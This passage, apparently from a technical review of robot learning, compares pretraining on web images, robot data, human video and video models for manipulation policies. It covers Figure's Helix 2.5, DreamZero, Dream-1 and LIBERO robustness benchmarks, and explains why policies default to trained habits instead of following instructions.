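Figure's comparison of Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 comes closest to including a VLM. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much chore data, even though Helix 02 had trained on recordings from the place where Figure tested it. This result favours Index, but the two policies belong to different generations and probably differ in more than their starting weights.

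The test also left out the situations in which a VLM has helped most. RT-2's advantage and π0.5's gain from web data came largely from working out which object an instruction referred to. The humanoid never had to identify a pill bottle or a picture of a celebrity from an instruction, because each policy had only one chore. Helix 2.5 does show that a robot can do familiar chores among unfamiliar furniture, toys and bedding without starting from a VLM. This weakens the argument that robots need web pretraining to cope with visual variety, at least where a dataset as large as Index is available.

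### Objections from other roboticists

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two competitors criticized the results soon after the announcement. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics and one of the main developers of ACT, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday Robotics has reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt involved one garment, while a towel trial in Figure's test involved four towels and the basket.

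Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning does not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes if it works every time in a new place.

Zhao's objection is right about the product, because few households would accept a robot that fails to finish nearly half its chores. Ensslen's objection confuses how reliable a robot is with how well it generalizes, which effective robustness is meant to separate. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time in new homes and 60% in familiar ones is unreliable but generalizes well, while one that falls from 99% to 56% generalizes badly. Figure reported no success rate for the same three policies in familiar homes. If Helix 02 really did about as well where it had trained, much of the 44% failure rate may come from the difficulty of the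 chores rather than from the new surroundings.

A milder doubt is that the homes may not have varied much. 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked much like 30 well-lit show homes. All of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the test provides little evidence about cramped flats elsewhere or poorly lit rooms.

### When human video helps a robot

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) suggests that varied robot data can determine whether human video is useful at all. The study, by Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, treated a person as one more kind of robot. People wore a phone on the head and a small camera on each wrist while they repeated a task. Software tracked 17 points on each hand in three dimensions and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger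 to compute where a gripper would be. It did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn when to close the gripper from robot data alone.

The team fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human video and robot recordings of the most similar task. They added no mechanism for matching hands to grippers. Each of the four tests contained something that only the human video showed:

| Test | Robot data showed | Only human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
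|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The task in other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The task in other homes | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dishes | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Eggs | Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the third gives a score for correctly placed objects. The egg row gives sorting accuracy. Placing eggs at random would score about 50%, so the robot without human video sorted barely better than chance. The team ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, enough to make the gain on the spice rack convincing but not the ten-point gain on the table. The conditions were also easier than Figure's, because people had recorded themselves in the same kitchen and bedroom where the robot then worked, while nobody had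 collected data in the 30 homes Figure used.

To find out why the method worked, the team repeated the tests with models pretrained on different amounts of robot data. One started from the VLM with no robot pretraining. Others had pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the scene and task combinations available for the test robots, and the last had also trained on data from other kinds of robot. The team fine-tuned each model with and without the human video and measured the difference.

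Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that human video did not help when the policy was pretrained on none or only 25% of the robot data. At 75% and above it helped considerably, and adding data from other robots increased the gain. On the dresser task, human video did not help at up to 50% of the robot data and may have hurt. On the egg task, the policy without human video stopped improving at about 60% of the robot data, while the policy with it continued to improve. The model could not learn from any amount of other robot data that brown eggs go in a particular carton, but more varied robot data made it better at learning this from a person.

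The team's explanation is that variety teaches the network to represent an action the same way whether a human or a robot performs it. In two-dimensional plots of the backbone's features, human and robot recordings formed separate groups in models with little pretraining and overlapped in models with a lot. Such plots can distort distances, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

This result is evidence against relying on web pretraining alone, since a VLM without robot data could not make use of the human video. All the models compared began from a VLM, so the result is not evidence against web pretraining as a starting point.

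Kareer and colleagues also sorted failures into "reasoning" failures, where the robot attempted the wrong step or placed something in the wrong spot, and "dexterity" failures, where it attempted the right thing but made a faulty movement. With human video, reasoning failures fell from 39% to 6% of attempts on the spice rack, from 62% to 23% on the dresser and from 39% to 13% on the table. Dexterity failures hardly changed on the spice rack and the table, but rose from 12% to 26% on the dresser, perhaps because the robot now got far enough to make them. On the eggs, by contrast, dexterity failures fell from 43% to 15% and reasoning failures hardly changed. Human video therefore mostly improved the robot's choice of what to do, which web data also improves.

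A separate comparison shows that the movements in the human video mattered too. In the spice rack and dresser tasks, one part of the policy names the next step and another carries it out. Training both parts on human video worked better than training only one on it. When only the part that names the steps was trained on the video, the other part sometimes carried out the wrong action, such as picking up a spice bottle that was already on the rack.

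The team then compared human video with robot data for the same purpose. For the eggs and the dresser, human video was nearly as good as a similar amount of data from the test robot. For clearing the table, it was clearly worse than the test robot's data and about as useful as 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm.

This study is in some tension with Helix 2.5, which gained a great deal from human recordings without any earlier pretraining on robots. Kareer and colleagues used about 14 hours of human video, while Figure's app collects about 30 hours every minute. Figure also used the human data at the start of training instead of the end, and its humanoid has a body more like a person's. Any of these factors could explain the different results, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

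### Pretraining on many robot tasks

The case for varied experience also draws on robot data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a policy on nearly 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained on each of those tasks alone. The trials were blind and in random order, with 1,800 on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

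The fine-tuned policy generally did better than the single-task policies, and its advantage was larger when test conditions differed from those in training. It also needed about three to five times less data to learn a new task to the same standard. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did not consistently beat the single-task policies. Performance rose steadily as the team added pretraining data, without the kind of threshold that Kareer and colleagues found for human video.

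Toyota's model is not a VLA, although it uses image and text encoders from CLIP, which learned from web data. Like Figure's experiment, the comparison measures what physical experience adds but doesn't show how it ranks against a VLM. The emoji study comes closer to comparing the two directly. In that study, robot pretraining helped with the movement and the VLM helped with recognizing the card, so it is hard to say that either matters more in general.

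### How success grows with the number of places

The idea that variety counts for more than volume already had experimental support in 2024. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers in many environments and with many objects. They then tested policies in new places and with new objects, in over 15,000 trials on physical robots. Each policy learned a single task, such as pouring water or putting a computer mouse in its place.

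They found that the distance from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of training environments or objects:

1 − score ≈ *c* · *N*^(−*k*)

Here *N* is the number of environments or objects, and *c* and *k* are constants fitted for each task. For example, if *k* = 0.5 and a policy falls 40 points short of a perfect score after training in 8 environments, it would fall 20 points short with 32 environments and 10 points short with 128. Halving the gap takes four times as many environments, so progress is predictable, but each halving requires more new environments than the last.

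The number of demonstrations mattered much less. Once a policy had enough examples from each environment, more demonstrations there barely improved its performance elsewhere. The team therefore recommended collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a different object and about 50 demonstrations in each. Working this way for one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with unseen objects.

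These policies also needed some web pretraining. Their image encoder, DINOv2, had learned from a large collection of uncaptioned web images. The policy scored close to zero when the team trained the encoder from scratch or froze its pretrained weights. In this experiment, training in more varied places helped only when the encoder was pretrained and could keep learning.

Later work has extended the approach from single tasks to broad pretraining. Black and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained π0.5 on up to 104 locations. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrains a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person human video labelled with hand movements. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting movements on held-out recordings by about the same amount. A short second training stage on matched human and robot recordings then adapted the policy to the robot.

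Figure reports a similar regularity for Index. It pretrained four models of equal size on nested portions of the dataset, each portion twice as large as the one before, and fine-tuned each model on the same chore data. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly as the pretraining data grew. A curve fitted to the results from the smaller portions predicted the result for the largest one, with an error of 0.54% of the total change. The company has committed $3.5 billion to computing power based on this programme, so it has a large financial stake in the trend continuing.

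A policy can predict recorded actions slightly better and still fail as often when it runs by itself, because its errors compound. *EgoScale* partly addresses this concern, because its prediction error correlated strongly with performance on real robots. Figure has published success rates only for a model without Index and for the full Helix 2.5. Those two results don't show whether doubling the human video would raise the 56% success rate to nearer 60% or 80%.

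## The view that video pretraining teaches new movements better

The company Figure pays people to film themselves at work, but the web already has many videos of people tying laces, ironing shirts and stacking boxes. Several groups now pretrain robot policies on ordinary video instead of captioned pictures. A photograph captioned "untying a shoelace" shows what a lace and a hand look like, but not which way the loops move when someone pulls on them. A network trained to predict the next frames of a video has to learn that movement too, and every pair of consecutive frames is a training example.

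In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that RT-2 could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift because its robot data contained the movement and its web data contained the face. They argue that a VLA told to untie a shoelace fails if no robot recording shows how, because recognizing a shoelace doesn't provide the finger movements needed to untie it. The start-up Embo (2026) makes a similar case for a model it is building, though its announcement gives no results. Video doesn't record contact forces, so the argument for video is stronger for the path and order of a movement than for how hard to grip.

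### Predicting the film and the movement together

A world-action model is a policy built on a pretrained video model that predicts future images together with actions. The design rests on splitting the policy into two factors:

p(future frames, actions | past frames, instruction) = p(future frames | past frames, instruction) × p(actions | past and future frames)

The first factor describes how the scene should look as the task proceeds, and the model has already learned much of this from web video. The second, called inverse dynamics, gives the motor commands that lead from one frame to the next. It does not depend on the instruction, because moving the gripper a given way takes the same command whether the robot is painting or ironing. In principle, a robot could learn inverse dynamics from any varied recordings of its own body and then apply it to predicted frames of a task it has never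 done.

Some designs predict the frames first and use a separate network to recover the actions. DreamZero, the model that Ye and colleagues built, generates both in a single network of 14 billion parameters that starts from Wan2.1, an open video model. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the last few seconds of camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It starts from random noise for the next 1.6 seconds of video and for the 48 actions that go with them.
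3. It removes the noise from both by flow matching, the method π0 uses for actions alone.
4. The robot executes the actions while the network computes the next chunk.
5. Real camera images replace the predicted frames in the network's memory, so an error in the imagined video does not carry over into the next prediction.

Errors in the robot's own movements can still compound, as they do for other policies.

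Generating video is slow. The first version took 5.7 seconds per chunk, and extensive engineering cut this to 150 milliseconds on two data-centre processors. The fastest version denoises the actions in a single pass while the imagined video is still mostly noise. It scored 74% at clearing a table, and a version that takes four passes scored 83%.

Video models can also help a robot without running on it. DreamGen (Nvidia, 2025) used a video model to generate synthetic robot recordings, and a humanoid then performed 22 new behaviours although people had teleoperated it on only one pick-and-place task. π0.7 lies between the two designs, because a separate model generates pictures of the goal and a VLM-based policy chooses the movement.

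### Ironing, handshakes and shoelaces

To train DreamZero, Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of recordings with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They retired each task after 50 recordings, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. They also trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same data, starting one version of each from VLM weights alone and the other from the released policy, which had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data.

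All the tests took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. Ten tasks appeared in the training data and ten did not, with 80 attempts per model on each set. The scores give partial credit for progress through a task:

| Starting point | Tasks in the training data | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | Near 0% | Under 1% |
| VLM, then thousands of hours of robot data | 27.4% | 16.3% |
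| Video model (DreamZero) | 62.2% | 39.5% |

DreamZero scored 85.7% at taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% at shaking hands. Ye and colleagues count a task as unseen if the training data lacks its combination of movement and object type, so folding socks would be unseen to a robot that had folded only shirts. Some of the unseen tasks, such as stacking cubes and folding a map, were similar to what the robot had already done in stacking bowls and folding clothes. Ironing and shaking hands were newer to it, so they are stronger evidence that video pretraining teaches new movements better.

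The VLAs with earlier robot training often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some credit. These wrong-task failures suggest that the policies defaulted to the most common movement in their training data.

The team repeated the experiment with a single Franka arm and the public DROID data, using 20 tasks whose verbs do not occur in DROID. DreamZero averaged 49% progress, compared with 33% for π0.5 and 31% for GR00T. It completed the task in only 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for GR00T and 3 for π0.5.

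Video without recorded actions may also help. Adding 12 minutes of first-person human video of nine of the unseen tasks raised DreamZero's score on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, had to track people's hands to obtain actions for π0.5. DreamZero's scores have standard errors of 8 to 10 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

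### How much credit the video model deserves

Unlike Figure's experiment, these experiments compare a VLM with a video model as a starting point for training on the same robot data. The result strongly favours video, but the near-zero scores of the VLAs that started from a VLM alone need explaining. Fang and colleagues trained π0 from a VLM on BridgeV2 alone, and it succeeded in 68% of attempts in their original simulated scenes, so a similar policy should be able to learn to put fruit on a plate.

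Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of data, because they think a VLA needs many repetitions of each task and their recordings deliberately avoided repetition. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, a VLA enlarged to DreamZero's size scored 0% and often hovered near the objects without touching them, while DreamZero scored 50%. This is good evidence that the video model learns more from varied recordings, but weaker evidence about how well a VLA would generalize with data and training settings that suited it. After fine-tuning on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single task, the VLAs with earlier robot training roughly matched DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing a table, and fell behind only at packing fruit.

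DreamZero also did better with varied training data, scoring 50% on the same easy tasks, compared with 33% when it was trained on 500 hours of repetitive recordings. A version with 5 billion parameters scored 21%, because errors in its imagined video led to wrong movements. Every version in these comparisons started from a pretrained video model, so the comparisons don't separate the benefit of pretraining on web video from the benefit of learning to predict frames during robot training.

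### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

Members of the DreamZero team later founded Dream Labs, which released a commercial world-action model, Dream-1, in October 2026. They had been struck by how quickly DreamZero adapted to a new robot. After 30 minutes of recordings from a pair of YAM arms, it could pick up objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents Dream-1 as able to control two-armed robots with simple two-fingered grippers without any recordings from those robots.

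Dream Labs' videos show robots folding a shirt, hanging a mug on a hook, scooping a cat's litter box, putting a straw into a bottle and drying a plate with a towel. Outside testers from Paris to Jakarta supplied some of the clips, and one of the robots is a PR2, a research model released 18 years ago. The company also shows 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five clips for each. It labels these clips as picked, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

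Part of the transfer comes from the choice of output. 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, a Chinese news report, that Dream-1 outputs where the gripper should go and how far it should open, and the robot's own software works out the commands for each joint. The model therefore does not have to account for much of the difference between two arms. The drawback is that Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles, when a joint reaches its limit, or when an arm's geometry is very different. It also does not yet support driving, walking, many-fingered hands or whole-body control. For robots or tasks it can't handle, customers can send demonstrations and receive a fine-tuned version.

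In an evaluation published by Dream Labs, the model scored 59% on average and cost about a sixteenth as much per attempt as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Koetsier (2026), in *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?*, reports an 80% success rate on simple pick-and-place tasks. He also reports that the model learns from videos of people doing everyday tasks, so the gripper commands, the human video and the video backbone could each account for some of its success on new robots. Testing a VLA with the same data and the same kind of output would help separate these effects. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot policies by November 2026, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture.

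### When the actions ignore the film

Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the generated video, which the robot then faithfully acted out. If this is generally true, better video models will produce better robots with little further work. But *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the video part of a policy can predict the right future while the action part produces actions that don't match it.

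Their own policy is π0 with its VLM replaced by Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video model with about 2 billion parameters. The video model receives the current image and the instruction and partly denoises a prediction of the future that covers less than two seconds. An action expert then takes the video model's internal features as input and generates the movement. The expert doesn't receive the instruction, so any information about which task to perform must come through those features.

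The tests recombine things that a policy already knows. For example, the training data might show the robot dropping cream cheese into a bowl and, in a separate task, lifting that bowl onto a cabinet. The test then asks it to move the cream cheese to the cabinet. There are three sets of ten simulated tasks, all based on LIBERO:

- In the goal set, a familiar object goes to a destination it never reached in training, such as a wine bottle on the stove.
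- In the object set, the items have exchanged places, so a policy that has memorized where the butter stands picks up something else.
- In the spatial set, the robot puts new objects on the familiar plate, or handles the familiar bowl in arrangements absent from training.

| Policy | Pretrained on | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Images and text, then robot data | 94.2% | 1.7% |
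| π0.5 | Images and text, then robot data | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Video | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | Video | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT | Video | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| Mishra and colleagues' policy | Video | 94.3% | 55.7% |
| The same with their remedy | Video | 94.0% | 59.4% |

The three earlier video-based policies did worse than π0.5 on the new combinations, so a video backbone alone does not provide this ability. The 55.7% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from 60 configurations that the team tried on these same tests.

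Four versions of the policy, which differed only in how the team trained them, all succeeded on 93% to 97% of the familiar tasks but on 30% to 56% of the new combinations, so they differed clearly in effective robustness. In the two better versions, the team trained only small matrices added to the video model and left its original weights unchanged. In the other two, it retrained the whole video model, which apparently erodes the model's knowledge much as robot training can erode a VLM's.

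In two recorded episodes, the action expert's movement did not match the video model's prediction. In a familiar task, the video model predicted the wrong future, but the action expert still carried out the correct movement, which it had memorized. In a new combination, the video model predicted the right plan, but the action expert followed a path from the training data instead.

### The temporal ratio

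To measure how much the actions depend on the imagined future, Mishra and colleagues use the network's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. They define

temporal ratio = attention to the future frames / attention to the current frame

The action expert's input covers the current frame and four imagined steps, so if attention is spread evenly over all five, the ratio of attention on the imagined steps to attention on the current frame is 4. A ratio near 1 or below means the actions depend mostly on the present view. Noise in the future frames makes it easy for the expert to rely on the current frame, which is always sharp.

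The ratio was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. Within an attempt, it rose while the robot was, in effect, choosing an object or a destination, and fell during a grasp or a careful placement. A low ratio can be appropriate, since the robot needs the exact current position of a jar to close its fingers on it.

The remedy, called adaptive guidance, uses this pattern while the policy runs and needs no retraining. At each step, the action expert also computes a movement from video features made without the instruction, and another from a longer imagined future. The policy then adjusts its movement:

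guided = ordinary + *w*₁ × (ordinary − without instruction) + *w*₂ × (longer future − ordinary)

The first difference isolates the effect of the instruction, and the second isolates the effect of looking further ahead. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ have base values of 0.1 and 0.3, which the policy multiplies by the relative rise in the temporal ratio since the start of the attempt. If the ratio has risen from 2 to 3, the multiplier is 0.5 and the weights are 0.05 and 0.15. If the ratio has fallen, the guidance switches off. With constant weights, success on familiar tasks dropped from 94.3% to 84.3% because the guidance disturbed the grasps.

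Adaptive guidance raised success by only 3.7 points on the new combinations and left it at 40.0% in the object set. This may be because guidance acts only when attention to the future has risen, so it does little for a policy that does not attend to a correct prediction at any point in an attempt. Guidance can also amplify the mistake when the prediction is wrong.

Trials with a pair of physical YAM arms are a fairer test, because the team reused the settings it had chosen in simulation. It trained the policies on 5,600 recordings of 24 tasks and tested them on eight tasks with several possible objects and destinations. The team designed the test so that a policy that handled objects precisely but could not generalize would average 50%. In 60 trials each, π0 succeeded 22 times, π0.5 33 times, the new policy 43 times and its guided version 50 times. The guided version's lead over π0.5 is too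 large to be explained by chance, but its lead over the unguided version could be due to chance.

### Where the split goes

Video pretraining does not remove the split between understanding and execution, which in a VLA lies between the backbone and the action expert. The policy that Mishra and colleagues built is weakest at turning the predicted future into movement, while DreamZero's weak point is mostly the prediction itself.

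The two models differ in several ways that could explain this. DreamZero is about seven times as large, generates video and actions in one network, and learned from 500 hours of varied recordings, while the simulated policies learned from 50 demonstrations per task. The single network is probably not the main reason, because Cosmos-Policy also generates video and actions together and succeeded on only 10.5% of the new combinations. With so few tasks, an action expert can do well in training by memorizing paths, so training does little to make it use the predicted future. Varied recordings make memorizing harder, which would fit DreamZero's results, but nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of data and measured how often its actions depart from its video.

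The last centimetre of a movement still seems to depend on robot data. The temporal ratio falls during grasping, which is when the policy relies least on what it learned from web video about how a task unfolds. Ye and colleagues also expect DreamZero to struggle with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. They think their preference for variety over repetition may be partly responsible, and they cite early results in which another world-action model did well at tasks with millimetre tolerances.

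## Does the policy follow the instruction or repeat a habit?

An action expert can ignore the instruction, just as it can ignore the future that its video model predicts. If a scene appeared with only one task in training, the success rate on that task won't show whether the policy follows the instruction, so experimenters keep the scene and change the request. A robot that repeats a habit then performs the old task, often skilfully. More grasping practice won't fix this wrong-task failure, though it may well fix an execution failure.

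Most of the evidence comes from altered versions of LIBERO, because the original's test scenes are nearly the same as its training scenes.

### Seven changes to familiar tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten openly available policies on LIBERO's tasks, changing one thing at a time. They then used the seven kinds of change to build a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The first column of results below gives the average drop across the ten policies, and the other two give the success rates of π0 and of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

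| What changed | Average drop | π0 (94.2% before) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 points | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 points | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Noise and blur in the images | 40 points | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Extra or moved objects | 30 points | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 61.0% | 81.5% |
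| Background textures | 23 points | 78.5% | 92.4% |

Adding extra objects barely reduced several policies' performance, but moving the target reduced it a lot, which suggests that they had memorized the target's position. Training OpenVLA-OFT on 20,000 more varied recordings raised its success rate with altered cameras to 92.8%, but it succeeded only 30.3% of the time with altered starting poses.

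Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies seemed robust to rewording because they largely ignored the words. Success had dropped only modestly when some instructions were made long and chatty and others replaced an object's name with a description. To check whether the policies were using the instructions, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success rate on LIBERO's object tasks hardly changed. They then changed the request, for instance to the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot had always picked up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the robot still tended to go for the original target.

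That conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT better than the others. When instructions were reworded, π0 dropped 33 points and the original OpenVLA dropped 50, so the text does affect them. In INT-ACT, π0 also dropped about 10 points when the instruction used an unusual verb. These policies may treat an instruction as a label for a memorized task. If so, changing the label can disrupt them even though they make little use of its meaning.

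### Moved objects and new goals

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, built a second altered version, which includes tasks that a policy cannot solve by repeating what it did in training. The position tests put familiar objects in new places. The task tests ask for a different object or action. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, give the official results as averages over LIBERO's four suites:

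| Policy | New look for the object | New position | Reworded instruction | New task | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 52.8% |

The policies do well in the columns where the old movement still works and fail almost completely in the two where it doesn't. OpenVLA scores 97.3% on reworded instructions but zero on new tasks, so the high score is not good evidence of language understanding.

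In a set of smaller tests, Zhou and colleagues told a robot to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, it closed its gripper on empty air, and when they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing. Policies also failed to combine tasks they could do separately. The robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

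### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured wrong-task failures directly. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks in LIBERO's scenes, each with a feasible "counterfactual" instruction that differs from the one used in training. Some instructions ask for objects that had only been in the background during fine-tuning or had not appeared at all. For every attempt, the team recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They recorded the same two things for the task the robot had been trained on in that scene.

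| Policy | Touched requested object | Did requested task | Touched old task's object | Did old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

(A robot can touch both objects in one attempt.)

π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the one in the instruction. An ordinary success rate would show only the 13.2% and could suggest a clumsy robot. Execution failures were also common, since π0.5 touched the requested object more than twice as often as it finished the requested task.

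The team then removed the old task's object from one set of 15 scenes and kept the instructions the same. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average over the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The robot could therefore already do many of the requested tasks, but the familiar object had drawn it away from them.

In LIBERO-CF, each scene strongly hinted at the task. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) removed that hint by giving a simulated arm the same five objects every time, with instructions such as "grasp the mug", and still found a habit. The policy, a 450-million-parameter VLA called SmolVLA, was trained on recordings in which each object appeared in only three of five regions of the table. In those regions, the arm always ended near the requested object and held it at the end in 44% of attempts. In the other two, it ended near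 the object in 2% of attempts and never held it, although it still grasped something in 31%. The policy used the instruction, but it had apparently learned to associate each object's name with particular regions.

The harder test, which places objects anywhere on the table, is less informative about language understanding. SmolVLA succeeded only 2% of the time, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations, but it reached only 15% even with a single object on the table, when it had no choice to make. Execution this poor hides any understanding the policy has of the instruction.

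### Why the instruction adds so little

Fang, Feng and colleagues and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain the habit with Bayes' rule. For an observation *o*, an instruction ℓ and an action *a*,

p(*a* | *o*, ℓ) ∝ p(*a* | *o*) × p(ℓ | *o*, *a*)

The first factor is the probability of an action in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The second measures how well the instruction fits that action. If each training scene had only one task, the first factor alone fits the data and the second adds nothing.

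As an invented example, take a table with a mug and a bowl. Out of 100 recordings, 98 show the robot reaching for the mug and two show it reaching for the bowl, each with the matching instruction. From the picture alone, the policy learns to give the mug a probability of 0.98 and the bowl 0.02. Suppose it has also learned, but only loosely, what the words mean. It gives the instruction "pick up the bowl" a probability of 0.8 if the movement goes to the bowl and 0.2 if it goes to the mug. When someone asks for the bowl, the two products are:

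- bowl: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016
- mug: 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196

The robot reaches for the bowl with probability 0.016 / 0.212, or about 8%, even though the instruction fits the bowl four times as well as the mug. The instruction would have to fit the bowl more than 49 times as well to make the bowl the more likely choice. With 50 recordings of each object, the same fourfold difference would send the robot to the bowl 80% of the time.

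With unbalanced data, training also does little to improve the policy's understanding of the words. The training loss is the average of −log p(*a* | *o*, ℓ). In this example, a policy that ignores the instruction and assigns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has a loss of about 0.098, while one that follows the instruction perfectly has a loss of zero. Using the instruction can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.098, compared with 0.693 for the balanced recordings. If all 100 recordings showed the mug, it would not lower the loss at all. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the instruction can lower the loss by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. That uncertainty is small in most robot datasets because one instruction goes with hundreds of camera frames, and the frames usually reveal the task.

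The ten tasks in LIBERO's goal suite share one scene, so the picture can't identify the task. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept 98.2% success on the object suite but fell to 10.0% on the goal suite, which is what a robot would score by doing the same task every time. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The three policies relied on the picture to different degrees. Averaged over all four suites without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%, but π0 only 18.5%.

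### Teaching the action expert to move before it reads

The explanation suggests recording several tasks in every scene, as the BridgeData V2 team did. Xu and colleagues wanted a remedy for data that already exist. Their method, action expert pretraining (APT), relies on a different kind of balance. Instructions are few and repetitive, but every camera frame has its own action, so pairs of frames and actions are balanced even where the language isn't. Training has two stages, followed by the usual fine-tuning on a particular task:

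1. The team freezes the VLM, hides the instruction and trains the action expert to predict movements from images alone. The expert learns p(*a* | *o*), the whole range of things a robot might do in a scene.
2. It then adds new layers that admit the instruction, with a learned gate on how much of the VLM's features each layer receives, and trains the whole policy.

In the second stage, the expert already gets everything it can out of the images, so it can only reduce the loss further by using the instruction. This argument is not conclusive, because the data still limit how much the instruction can reduce the loss, and that limit is as low as before. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

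On LIBERO-PRO's two hardest kinds of change, the averages over the four suites were:

| Policy | New positions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, backbone protected from the expert's gradients | 20% | 18% |
| APT, backbone trained too | 27% | 28% |

LangForce, another recent method, trains a policy so that its actions depend strongly on the instruction. It improves on new tasks but does badly when objects move. APT improves on π0.5 in both columns, though it still fails in nearly three quarters of the attempts. It scores 96.1% on the original LIBERO, about the same as π0.5's 96.9%, so its improvement is in effective robustness.

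A separate simulated test isolates the effect of the pretraining. The robot had to move one of four randomly placed objects to a plate or bowl, following randomly chosen instructions. With unseen objects, the team's architecture succeeded 56% of the time after ordinary training and 84% after two-stage training. Blocking the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, the core of knowledge insulation, raised success only to 58% when used alone. If this holds up elsewhere, some of the damage that researchers attribute to erosion of the backbone comes from the expert learning to act without using the instruction.

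On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 36 of 80 attempts with unseen objects, containers or surroundings, and APT succeeded in 61. The two policies have different backbones and represent actions differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the pretraining contributed. The policies differed most when one prompt contained two tasks, such as storing tea bags in a box and then putting a pepper on a plate. π0.5 could do each task separately, but given both, it kept trying to put everything in the box. APT mostly moved on to the second task.

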